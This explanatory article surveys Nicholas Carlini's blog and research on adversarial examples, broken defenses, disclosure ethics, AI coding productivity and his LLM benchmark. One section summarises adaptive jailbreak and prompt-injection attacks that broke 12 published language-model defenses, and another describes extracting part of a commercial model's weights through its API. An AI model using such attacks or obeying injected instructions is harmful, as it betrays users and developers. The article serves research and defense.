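# Nicholas Carlini's blog on adversarial machine learning, AI security and language models

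## Who is Nicholas Carlini, and what does his blog say about attacks and defenses?

Nicholas Carlini is a computer security researcher who attacks machine learning systems, programs that learn their behavior from data, to show where they fail. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013 and a doctorate there in 2018. He then joined Google Brain, a research group later merged into Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. In March 2025, after disagreements with DeepMind's leadership over publishing security research, he moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that he was committing to only a year there, but he was still at the company in 2026, when the software developer Simon Willison relayed a report that Carlini and two colleagues were meeting the US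 Commerce Department.

Carlini's personal website has pages for papers, talks and code, and a blog under the heading "Writing". In 2022 he posted a complaint about plagiarism in a machine learning paper, a checklist for researchers about to release a paper, and the fifth part of a series on building circuits inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Elsewhere he has posted lists of papers, interactive quizzes in which visitors predict what AI can do, and programs he calls "useless code", such as a tic-tac-toe game written as a single call to a text-printing function. Most of the research behind the blog consists of attacks, a preference he defends in the essay *Why I Attack*.

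### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, explains the idea with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which every pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If an attacker shifts each pixel in a picture of a 7 by at most 0.3 in either direction, the picture looks smudged, but people still read it as a 7. With the right pattern of shifts, a simple classifier (a model that sorts images into a fixed set of classes) outputs 0 instead. Researchers have also made stop signs that look normal to people but that a self-driving car's model labels as speed limit signs.

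Finding the right pattern is easier than it sounds because a neural network is a very long formula. For each pixel, calculus gives how much a small change would raise or lower the model's score for each class. These slopes form the gradient. Developers train a network by following a gradient downhill in small steps, adjusting the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. An attacker uses the same procedure, called gradient descent, but keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image.

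The attacker also needs a way to measure how slight a change is. Researchers commonly use the number of pixels changed (L₀), the straight-line distance between the two images (L₂), or the largest change to any single pixel (L∞, also called the max-norm). A defense is a change to a model or system meant to make attacks on it fail. Its designers usually state its strength using one of these measures, for instance 95% accuracy on MNIST against any change of up to 0.3 per pixel.

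### The 2016 attack

In 2016 one defense looked very good. Its inventors reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. That July Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke it with a slightly modified standard attack, forcing the wrong answer of their choice on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. (David Wagner was Carlini's doctoral adviser.) A month later came the general method that made Carlini's name. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

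minimize ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here x is the original image and δ the change that the attacker adds to it. The first term, ‖δ‖ₚ, is the size of that change, with p set to 0, 2 or ∞ according to the chosen measure. The function f is a penalty for not yet having fooled the model: it falls to zero or below exactly when the model assigns the changed image to t, the class the attacker wants. The positive number c sets how much that penalty counts against the size of the change. The best version of f that they found was

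f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ),

where x′ is the changed image, Z(x′)ᵢ is the model's raw score for class i before it converts scores to probabilities, and κ is a margin, normally zero, that an attacker can raise to get a more confident mistake. Suppose the model gives a picture a score of 12 for "7" and 4 for "0", and the attacker wants "0". Then f is 8. Gradient descent nudges the pixels so as to close the gap, and once "0" draws level the penalty vanishes and only the size of the change is left to reduce. If c is too small the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large the search grabs at the target class and makes clumsy, oversized changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that worked.

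This attack beat defensive distillation, where earlier attacks failed, because it targets the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities. To distill a network defensively, a developer trains it while dividing its raw scores by a constant, 100 in the most effective setting, then trains a second network of the same shape on the first one's probabilities, with the same division. The developer drops the division when using the second network. By then, that network has learned to produce raw scores about 100 times larger than normal, so its probabilities round to 0 or 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic and their gradient rounds to zero. An attack that follows this gradient fails, even though adversarial examples still exist. An attack on the raw scores can find them because it uses values from before the rounding.

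Carlini and Wagner reached 100% success against distilled networks under all three measures, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The defense helped a little, raising the average L₂ change that the attack needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. That is very little protection compared with the claimed drop in attack success from 95% to 0.5%.

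In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022), Carlini stands by the paper's core message that people should measure robustness with attacks built on gradient descent. Other researchers at the time were designing clever special-purpose attacks, which he thinks leave no room for the further adjustments needed to attack a defended model. But he calls his own attack too complicated. It ran up to 10,000 steps of descent for each of twenty trial values of c and used an elaborate trick to keep pixels in range, and each refinement gained only about 5%. He calls plain gradient descent, the basis of other researchers' follow-up, projected gradient descent, "simpler, and as a result, better." It works nearly as well and is far easier to understand.

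The 2016 experiments partly support him on this. Switching between the best and worst versions of f, the function being minimized, changed the quality of the results by a factor of three, while the method for keeping pixels in range mattered much less.

He also admits that the paper reads as if the field began in 2014. He hadn't read earlier papers titled "Adversarial Machine Learning". Two of the listed equations contain harmless errors. The paper also dealt only with small pixel changes, though a real attacker may often be able to change an image freely or create a new one. Reviewers at a European security conference had rejected the paper for having "no real insights", but by Carlini's count it later became the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. He attributes this mostly to luck and timing.

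### Why old attacks are not a test

The inventors of defensive distillation had tested it against the attacks that existed. Carlini repeatedly argues that this is no test at all, because designers build a defense with the known attacks in mind, so those attacks are almost guaranteed to fail. The meaningful test is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines as one that an attacker constructs after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works.

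Their study was a survey of a whole conference. They took the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that argued for robustness against an attacker with full access to the model and offered no mathematical proof of it. Seven of the nine relied on what they call obfuscated gradients: the design of the defense made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. They broke six of these completely and one partially. (Their conclusion speaks of circumventing seven of nine, which counts the partial break. One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its inventors had not intended as a defense.)

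Defenses can make gradients useless in several ways, and each has a remedy. Some put a step with no usable gradient, such as image compression, in front of the classifier. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real step on the forward pass, then computed the gradient on the backward pass as if the step did nothing or were a similar, smooth function. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough for the attack. They called this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Other defenses add randomness, so that the gradient from one run is misleading on the next. One defense resized and padded each image at random, and its inventors had dismissed a thorough attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero.

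The most instructive failure is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers also trained the model on adversarial examples from their own attack, and reported 80% accuracy under that attack. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, while a model trained on strong adversarial examples without the encoding managed about 50%. The designers' weak attack had inflated the reported accuracy, and training against it had also left them with a worse model than the one they were trying to improve.

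That ordinary model was also one of the two defenses, out of nine, whose claimed robustness Athalye and colleagues could not reduce. Both used this method, called adversarial training. The model's designers had attacked it properly and claimed only the robustness that remained. A defense can therefore pass adaptive testing, though this one still got more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images wrong.

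This standard arguably has no end point, because an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method will, and a failed attack may only mean that the attacker didn't try hard enough. Athalye and colleagues accept this asymmetry and offer a set of warning signs that an evaluation has gone wrong: a single-step attack does better than one with many steps, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient descent missed, or an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. These checks catch many unsound defenses, but passing them doesn't prove that a defense is sound.

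### The Sabre case

Six years later, in May 2024, Carlini wrote about flaws in Sabre, a defense accepted that year by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top security conferences. Sabre's designers reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. This is impossible because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a change of 0.5 is enough to turn every digit into the same solid gray square, and a model can then do no better than guess among ten digits. They also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). When Carlini objected, they answered that the defense strips noise from the images. Carlini replied that, in that case, leaving the image unchanged would be a stronger attack than theirs.

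The cause was a bug in the evaluation code, which applied BPDA where it did not belong. Carlini changed one line and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers said their first code release had been incomplete and issued a new one, with a rounding step their paper had not described. This time the evaluation did not use BPDA where it was needed, and Carlini again broke the defense by changing one line. A third version, with some 300 lines of changes, arrived in late May, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

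The designers argued that the missing components were not fundamental and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini's reply seems decisive. If the defense fails without a component, that component is fundamental and belongs in the paper. Most defenses in security eventually break, and he doesn't blame anyone for that. He asks only that breaking one should take a new idea, and that someone reviewing the paper should notice when the reported numbers are impossible. By then he had broken more than 30 published defenses.

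### Defenses for language models

Researchers have kept the same habits in their work on language models, which are trained to predict text and then used for chat, writing and programming. An attacker may use a jailbreak, an input that makes the model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Another attack is prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against these attacks and broke all 12, with success rates above 90% for most. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

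Their attacks all use a loop of proposing inputs, scoring how close each came to working, keeping the best and revising them. Sometimes a search program ran the loop, sometimes a second language model that learned from its scores, and sometimes people, more than 500 of whom joined an online competition. Two of the defenses work by drawing the model's attention back to the user's request, one of them by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Injections from a benchmark's fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while those found by the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

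Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluation is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago, since many researchers just rerun a stored list of old jailbreaks. They explain that adaptive testing is easy with images, because a fast algorithm finds adversarial examples better than any person could. Automated attacks on language models are slow and unreliable, and skilled people still do better, so a proper test takes more work and researchers are more tempted to skip it.

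How much this counts against the 12 defenses depends on what they are needed for. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a large computing budget and test whether a defense can be broken at all. They count it as broken even if beating it takes a cluster of processors a full day. That is fair by the standards of cryptography, but a company that faces mostly casual attackers might still find such a defense useful.

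### The list of papers

The blog also has a record of the field's size, *A Complete List of All (arXiv) Adversarial Example Papers*, which Carlini began in 2019. It includes papers from arXiv, the public server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, if they are mainly about adversarial examples or use them extensively. The list became a common reference, and Peter Lorenz (2024) credits it as the model for his own similar list. In a shorter guide to essential reading, last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put the full list at more than 1,000 papers and called it unfiltered. The full list stopped updating in September 2025. It had reached 13,697 entries, or roughly 2,000 new papers a year, according to Waseda University, which announced a continuation in *New pages*.

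Carlini says that thousands of papers have produced few effective defenses. In 2024 he wrote that the toy problems the field set itself between 2013 and 2016 remained unsolved after a decade of work. The list of papers can't establish this by itself. It omits work that never appeared on arXiv, doesn't judge quality, and mixes attacks and defenses with many other kinds of paper, so its total can't be used to calculate a success rate. The 30-odd defenses he broke are also weak evidence about thousands of papers, particularly since he chose which ones to attack. The ICLR study is better evidence than either number because the conference's reviewers, not Carlini, had selected the papers.

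## Why does he publish attacks, and when should a finding be held back?

Carlini wrote *Why I Attack* in June 2024 because some people were angry with him for breaking defenses. They said he didn't care about humanity and only wanted to make the designers look bad. In a podcast interview seven months later, *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), he went back over the essay's argument and conceded that he does security research because he enjoys attacking systems, not to do the most good. Someone who wanted to do the most good, he said, might become a doctor or study cancer, but he can't motivate himself to do work he doesn't find fun.

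### The motive and the justification

Carlini argues, roughly, that people should look for work they can devote themselves to and rule out anything that leaves the world worse off. From what remains, they should choose the work for which their skill multiplied by its importance is highest. He works on attacks because he thinks he is much better at them than at most other things he could do, and that they generally lead to progress. He thinks he would do less good if he moved to a nobler field and turned out to be mediocre at it. He has little respect for people whose work does net harm, since anyone can avoid that by doing nothing.

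The multiplication helps only if the second factor is positive. If publishing an attack does more harm than good, being very good at attacks makes matters worse. He and his critics disagree about whether publishing does more harm than good, and his enjoyment of the work isn't evidence either way. The justification therefore has to rest on a separate claim, that people who rely on a broken defense are better off knowing it is broken.

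In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), Carlini gave the example of someone who keeps their pictures off the internet because they are worried about AI training. They hear of a tool that is supposed to protect the pictures, so they post them. A year and a half later, training methods have changed, the protection no longer works, and they are worse off than if they had never heard of the tool. Carlini doesn't object to people taking risks with insecure systems when they think the benefit is worth it, but he wants them to know they are taking a risk.

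Carlini couldn't recall ever withholding an attack because of the harm it would cause, though he didn't rule out doing so one day. He mostly avoids the question by not looking for attacks that seem morally fraught. This policy is sensible, but he has to apply it before he knows what he will find, so it doesn't settle what to do with a finding that turns out worse than expected.

### The Glaze dispute

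The example of the worried artist came from a real case. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), including Carlini, tested three tools against imitation: Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Anyone can train an image generator a little further on a few of an artist's pictures and have it produce new pictures in that artist's style. The tools try to spoil this training by making small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. The principle is that of the adversarial example, except that here the artist is trying to fool the model. By 2024 people had downloaded such tools more than a million times.

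The team chose five historical and five contemporary artists and trained a generator on 18 protected pictures by each. They then showed crowd workers pairs of new images, one from that generator and one from a generator trained on unprotected pictures. Some workers judged which image looked better, and others judged which was closer to the artist's style. Workers would pick the first generator's image about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked very well. When the team used its best method of getting round the protection, workers picked that image more than 40% of the time for the median artist with each of the three tools. Even when nobody tried to get round Glaze, the median was 30%, while the results of the original Glaze evaluation implied 10% at most.

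Ten artists is a small sample, and the crowd workers who judged the copies weren't artists. Most artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of these protection tools. Hönig and colleagues defend the use of crowd workers by saying that ordinary people are the potential buyers, so a copy that convinces them can hurt an artist's business. That seems fair for lost sales. The protection also varied widely from artist to artist, and the tools gave artists no way to check how well their own work was protected.

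### Why nobody can patch a posted picture

Software security researchers argued for about twenty years over how to handle findings like this. Some wanted to tell everyone about a flaw at once, to warn people and put pressure on the company responsible, while others wanted to tell only the company. Most researchers now practice coordinated disclosure, which means they tell those who can fix the flaw, give them a deadline, and then publish. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Intel had about seven months, from June 2017 to January 2018, to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two serious attacks on computer processors, before the public learned of them. Carlini thinks the longer wait was justified because the flaws were hard to fix and criminals were unlikely to discover them soon. He defends the deadline in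 *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*, arguing that a company has little reason to fix a bug that nobody else knows about.

All of this assumes that the fix will reach the people at risk. When a company patches a browser, the update replaces the flawed version on users' computers. But once a picture is on the internet, anyone may have downloaded it or archived it, and the artist can't strengthen the protection on those copies. The protection also has to work against training methods that don't exist yet, because a forger can save the picture and wait for them. Hönig and colleagues told the toolmakers before publishing, and Glaze's makers responded with version 2.1, which resists the specific attacks in the study. But artists can use it only on pictures they post from then on, or on new copies of old ones.

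A long silence would therefore have achieved less than it usually does, and more artists would have posted work that they might otherwise have kept back. But the fact that nobody can protect the old pictures can also support holding the finding back, because a published way around the protection permanently helps forgers exploit those pictures. Hönig and colleagues reply that their most successful methods used only techniques older than the tools, so even unskilled forgers could have beaten the protection from the start. This answers only part of the objection, because a forger who has read that a technique works is better placed than one who merely could have tried it, and nobody knows how many had already found out for themselves.

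The case for telling artists that the tools fail is therefore stronger than the case for publishing exactly how they fail. Outsiders do need the details to check the claim, but in this case sharing the code privately was enough. Glaze's makers first tested the attack with their own version of it. After the team behind the attack shared its code, they added new results and acknowledged that the original produced better images.

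In their reply, Glaze's makers thanked the team for its rigorous testing and for telling them first. They confirmed that the attack removed much of version 1's protection and had some effect on version 2, but said that it often damaged the picture too, particularly faces and textured art. They mainly disagreed with what they took to be the paper's message, that imperfect protection is worse than none, and pointed out that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are all imperfect but useful. They wrote that artists suffer harm every day, and that most understand they are in a continuing fight and will treat their pictures again as the tool improves. Ben Zhao, one of the makers, has also told Scientific American that digital security "is always a cat-and-mouse game".

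The comparison with virus scanners is weaker than it looks, because an updated scanner protects the same computer tomorrow, while a newly treated picture leaves the earlier copies in circulation. But Carlini agrees with Glaze's makers more than their summary of the paper suggests. On Security Cryptography Whatever, he compared using such a tool to encrypting data with a key that is too short, which is better than no encryption and a mistake only for someone who needs secrecy. An artist who has to post pictures to find customers loses only some image quality by using Glaze, but one who would otherwise have stayed offline may lose a lot. How much good the warning did depends on how many artists would have stayed offline, and neither side has given an estimate.

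Artists don't seem to have abandoned the tools. When other researchers later reported weaknesses in Glaze and another tool, NightShade, the University of Cambridge put the tools' combined downloads at almost nine million. Artists may have known the risks and accepted them, as Glaze's makers would expect, or many may never have heard the warning.

The quarrel may also have prompted *Why I Attack*. The paper and the essay both date from June 2024, and one of the podcast's hosts recalled a "full disclosure spat" over Carlini's work on such tools. But when Carlini explained why he wrote the essay, he mentioned only anger about broken defenses in general. His public argument with the designers of Sabre, then only weeks old, would explain the essay equally well.

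### A flaw that companies could fix

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) faced an easier decision with *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They found that a customer could recover some of the secret numbers inside commercial language models just by sending requests. For less than $20, they extracted the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, and they estimated that extracting the same layer from a third, GPT-3.5 Turbo, would cost under $2,000. One layer is a small part of a model, but the companies kept even the size of their models secret, and nobody had extracted such precise information from a commercial language model before.

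Carlini and his co-authors told every vulnerable service that they knew of about the attack. They also told several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant would work there. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, confirmed the results with its help, and then deleted the data. The list of authors is a little unusual, because most worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and the attack worked on both companies' models.

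Both companies changed their APIs, the interfaces through which customers' programs send requests to a model. Carlini says the fixes came before the paper. OpenAI stopped customers from combining two features, but a slower and more expensive form of the attack remained possible. He is proud of this outcome because OpenAI made its API less useful to customers in order to make it more secure.

Waiting made sense here because each company controlled the interface and could protect its models by changing it. Carlini sees much less point in a waiting period for an ordinary adversarial example against an image classifier. Researchers have worked on that problem for ten years, and another 90 days won't solve it. He might still warn the company as a courtesy, so that it could block that particular attack.

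He also mentions biologists who say that a disclosure period wouldn't help with a recipe for a new pathogen. A deadline is pointless when there is no fix, but a researcher still has to decide whether to publish at once or never. That depends on who would use the information and what they would do with it. Carlini leans toward the habits of software security, partly, he admits, because he started out there. In January 2025 he said he had no good answer yet and expected the field to have established norms within a year or two.

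### Leaving Google DeepMind

Publication was also why he left Google DeepMind that March. In the post announcing the move, Carlini wrote that the science of security and of flaws in machine learning should be "open by default", because researchers have a lot to learn in little time and need to learn from one another. He also believed that scientists should communicate their results through papers written for other scientists, without a press release's puffery or a lawyer's hedging. He wrote that DeepMind's leaders didn't share these beliefs, and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He said he managed to keep publishing only because he was willing to force his way through, whatever the rules, though to outsiders he seemed to have no difficulty.

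He gave no examples. He had explained his complaints in more detail to his Google colleagues and saw no "compelling public interest" in repeating the specifics. This is consistent with his belief in openness, which concerns flaws in machine learning, not disputes with an employer. But readers have only his side, and can't tell whether DeepMind's leaders blocked sound papers, delayed them or only wanted changes in the wording. Some of these complaints would be much more serious than others.

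He spent several months choosing between joining Anthropic and founding a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, and briefly considered a university post. Anthropic attracted him mainly because he could influence the design of leading models before their release. He also thought himself better at technical work than at advising others. If the job went badly, he could leave after two months, whereas founding a nonprofit or becoming a professor would commit him and his donors or colleagues for two or three years.

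He acknowledged that joining another AI company might look odd after such a complaint. He had spent more than twenty hours talking to people at Anthropic, from the founders to junior researchers. As he understood it, Anthropic kept its work on training models and designing products private but published its safety research, because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and didn't know whether another researcher could get the same assurances, so his move is weak evidence of how freely other people at Anthropic can publish. He also warned readers never to trust a company completely. In his view, a company doesn't want anything, and what counts is what its people want and what its procedures make easy or hard. He planned to reconsider after a year, especially if general AI had begun to look possible, though he didn't expect general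 AI within two or three years.

### Openness when models find the flaws

By 2026 AI models were finding serious flaws in ordinary software, and Carlini was involved in this work. Users of the FreeBSD operating system discussed one such flaw in the forum thread *Claude Code cracks FreeBSD within four hours*, and one of them quoted a credit line naming Carlini. (Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.) That April, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to security researchers under a program called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him.

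The restriction was decided by Anthropic, Carlini's employer, and he may not share its view. Willison relayed a report that Carlini visited the Commerce Department during a dispute over export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, but the visit doesn't show what he thinks either. His remarks on disclosure in January 2025 and his post that March came before these events.

The best argument for restriction is that coordinated disclosure deals with one flaw at a time. A researcher who publishes a bug after 90 days has given the responsible company a chance to fix it. A company that releases a model able to find such bugs lets anyone find unreported flaws in programs whose maintainers have had no warning, and it has no single company to notify or patch to wait for first. A deadline may also fail if reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, as might happen to a small project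 run by volunteers. If a model found a weakness in a common encryption method, replacing that method everywhere could take years, and attackers could use the weakness to read other people's data in the meantime. A company in that position might want to restrict the finding as well as the model.

The best argument for openness is that if one company's model can find a flaw, an attacker with a similar model may soon find it too, and silence then keeps the flaw hidden only from defenders. One reason Carlini gave for the long secrecy over Spectre and Meltdown was that attackers were unlikely to find the flaws themselves, which is harder to believe once several companies have models that can find them. Restricting access to these models also leaves companies to decide which defenders get the best tools. It makes it harder for outsiders to check what the companies say about their own safeguards,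 and the history of broken defenses is a good reason to want that check.

Neither argument refutes "open by default", which was a claim about machine learning research and, as a default, allows exceptions. Carlini himself sometimes holds findings back for a time. It is harder to decide when a restriction should end. In ordinary disclosure it ends at a deadline, which binds the company because someone outside will publish once it passes. When a company restricts its own model or findings, no outsider holds it to a date. The norms that Carlini expected within a year or two would have to provide a substitute for that outside pressure.

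## How does he use language models, and how does he test them?

Carlini attacks machine learning models, but he also relies on language models in his own work. In *How I Use "AI"*, Carlini (2024) wrote that they had made him at least 50% faster at writing code for both research and hobby projects. He was answering people who called the technology pure hype. He set aside its future, its possible harms and the ethics of training on other people's work, and asked only whether the models available at the time were useful to him. As evidence, he published 50 of the more than 2,000 conversations he had started in the previous twelve months. He chose conversations that had helped him and admits that plenty of the others failed, so the examples don't show how often the models are useful.

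### What the models did for him

The essay sorts his uses under twelve headings. The notes to *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, an interview with him on the podcast Latent Space, list all twelve. Some headings cover writing new programs, from whole applications to scripts he would run once. Others cover chores, such as simplifying old code or fixing errors. The rest cover learning and looking things up, where he uses the model as a tutor, a search engine or a manual for unfamiliar software.

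GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the first version of Carlini's web quiz about what GPT-4 can do. Over a 30,000-word conversation, he asked for a basic structure and then added features one at a time. He also set up his text editor to call a model whenever a program stops with an error. The editor simultaneously requests an explanation and a patch that he can apply directly. In 2024 he was still better than the models at fixing bugs in most cases, but occasionally a model fixed one that would have been very hard to track down.

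He had models translate dozens of slow Python programs into C or Rust, which made them 10 to 100 times faster. One of these programs counts the characters in a file. He asked for an equivalent program in C, but the model's version works properly only on plain unaccented text. The reply included a warning about this. A programmer can judge whether the difference matters, but someone who couldn't read either program would have to notice the warning and understand it.

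### Judging models by what they can do

Carlini judges language models as interviewers judge job candidates, by what they can do. He can't count to ten in Mandarin and knows only one kind of database command, but that doesn't make him useless as a programmer. Similarly, he sees no point in dismissing a model because it can't count the words in a sentence, since nobody needs it to do that.

Carlini holds defenses to a stricter standard, calling one broken as soon as he finds inputs that beat it, because in security the attacker picks the input and will look for one that fails. A user of a language model can stick to tasks that models do well and throw away bad answers, but has to be able to recognize them. A model may give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, whereas Carlini knows that he can't speak Mandarin and would tell an interviewer so.

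People often told him that any computer science undergraduate could do the tasks in his examples. He agrees that an undergraduate could have rewritten that program in C in a few hours, but he has no undergraduate who will drop everything whenever he has a question. This is a good answer to the charge that models are useless, but in giving it he also concedes that they could do only the easy parts of his job. Working 50% faster means finishing in two-thirds of the time, so the 50% figure can be right only if easy work used to take up at least a third of his coding time, and more if the models' help wasn't instant. That is possible, since he says a large fraction of his daily work isn't glamorous.

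### Was he really 50% faster?

The figure is Carlini's own impression from 2024, and he didn't time himself with and without a model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later showed how unreliable such impressions can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, which took about two hours each. For each task they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then a random draw decided whether they could use it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Becker and colleagues measured the effect as

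S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so that −50% means half the time and +100% means twice as long. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact they took 19% longer. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists one of 38%.

On this scale, Carlini's "50% faster" is about −33%, meaning his work took two-thirds as long. The developers' tasks took about 1.49 times as long as they would have if the developers' belief had been right (1.19 ÷ 0.80). If Carlini misjudged his own speed by the same factor, his gain would disappear, because two-thirds of 1.49 is about 1.

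His error may have been smaller, because his work was very different. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict reviewers. The developers had little to learn from a model about code they knew so well. Carlini was often starting a small program in a framework he had never used, or writing a script that nobody would review. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier experiment closer to his kind of work, in which AI sped up developers writing a very basic web server by 56%. They add that this task probably resembles a lot of the models' training data. Carlini also built several things that he would never have attempted without a model, and a trial with tasks fixed in advance wouldn't include those.

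The trial therefore doesn't refute him, but it leaves little reason to trust the number. The conversations are better evidence, since readers can see what the models produced.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The confidence intervals, −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%, both include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the estimates probably understate the time saved. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and more developers now refused to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

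METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it bases this on conversations with participants, and its own first trial is the best reason to be wary of what developers believe about their speed.

### A benchmark made from his own questions

Carlini (2024) also checked more systematically whether models could do his work. In *My benchmark for large language models*, he introduced nearly 100 tests taken from his conversations with models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models, and he complained that most existing ones resembled student homework. He more often wants to start a new program from a description, change existing code, or find something hard to describe to a search engine. He worded the questions much as he would normally type them, without the bribes and threats that people were then adding to prompts in the hope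 of better answers.

Each test is a chain of steps in which the symbol >> means "and then do". Python, the language he wrote it in, normally uses that symbol to shift the binary digits of a number. Willison (2024), in *6th November 2024*, explains that Carlini redefined it so that a chain can begin with ordinary text and pass it along. Slightly simplified, one test looks like this:

`request >> LLMRun() >> ExtractCode() >> CRun() >> LLMVisionRun(question) >> SubstringEvaluator("USA")`

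The model under test must write a C program that draws the American flag as a .bmp image file. `LLMRun` sends the model this request. The reply may contain chat as well as code, so `ExtractCode` keeps only the first block of code. `CRun` compiles and runs that code in a container, a sealed-off environment that protects the rest of the computer. `LLMVisionRun` sends the resulting picture to a vision model, a language model that also accepts images, with a question about which flag it shows. The last step searches the answer for "USA" or, in the full version, "United States".

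This check can reject good programs and accept bad ones. If the vision model answered "the American flag", a good program would fail. By May 2024 the test also accepted "America", according to the project description copied in *Yet Another Applied LLM Benchmark* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The vision model might also mistake a few crude stripes for the flag and pass a bad program. Only a few of the tests need a second model as judge, and Carlini got almost identical results with a cheaper one. That is reassuring, though both judges came from OpenAI and might make the same mistakes.

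The same description gives the scores as of May 2024. The latest scores date from 2025.

| Model | Tests passed, May 2024 | Tests passed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | – | 71% |
| o3-mini | – | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | – | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | 44% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43% | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33% | – |
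| Mistral Large | 29% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 27% | – |
| Mistral Medium | 24% | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 18% | – |

Carlini edits the tests without warning, and by 2025 there were about 140 of them, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. But GPT-4o scored almost the same in both, which suggests that the newer models scored higher because they were more capable, not because the questions had become easier. The order of the top models means very little, because DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.5 Pro had only one try at each question, and luck alone could easily change such a score by two or three points.

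None of the models Carlini tried in February 2024 could recognize uuencoded text, an obsolete way of writing a file as ordinary characters, but four of the six he tried in 2025 could. On two versions of the flag test, GPT-4o succeeded in three of ten tries and o3-mini in all four.

Carlini says his benchmark isn't a serious academic one and that nobody should use it to decide which model is more capable, factual or safe. He thinks a failure means little, because he may have worded the question badly or the model may have given a function a name the test didn't expect. A pass means more, because a model doesn't write a working Rust program by luck. The benchmark also leaves out much of what he uses models for, because he includes only tests that a computer can check.

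The questions are also public, so newer models may have seen them in training. Carlini doesn't care whether a model has memorized an answer as long as the answer is right. That makes sense if he asks the same question again, but he also offers the benchmark to people choosing a model for practical work, who need to know how well it will answer questions it hasn't seen.

Edward Yang, a software engineer, argued in 2025 that programmers should keep personal benchmarks. This is a good answer to the narrowness of Carlini's collection, because different tasks matter to different programmers. Keeping the questions private would also keep them out of training data, but then nobody else could check the results.

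### When there is no test to run

In December 2024 and January 2025, Carlini let language models write the biography on his homepage. GPT-4o wrote that he held a postdoctoral position from 2020 to 2023, although he was at Google the whole time. Many researchers take such a position after a doctorate, so a reader who didn't know him would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

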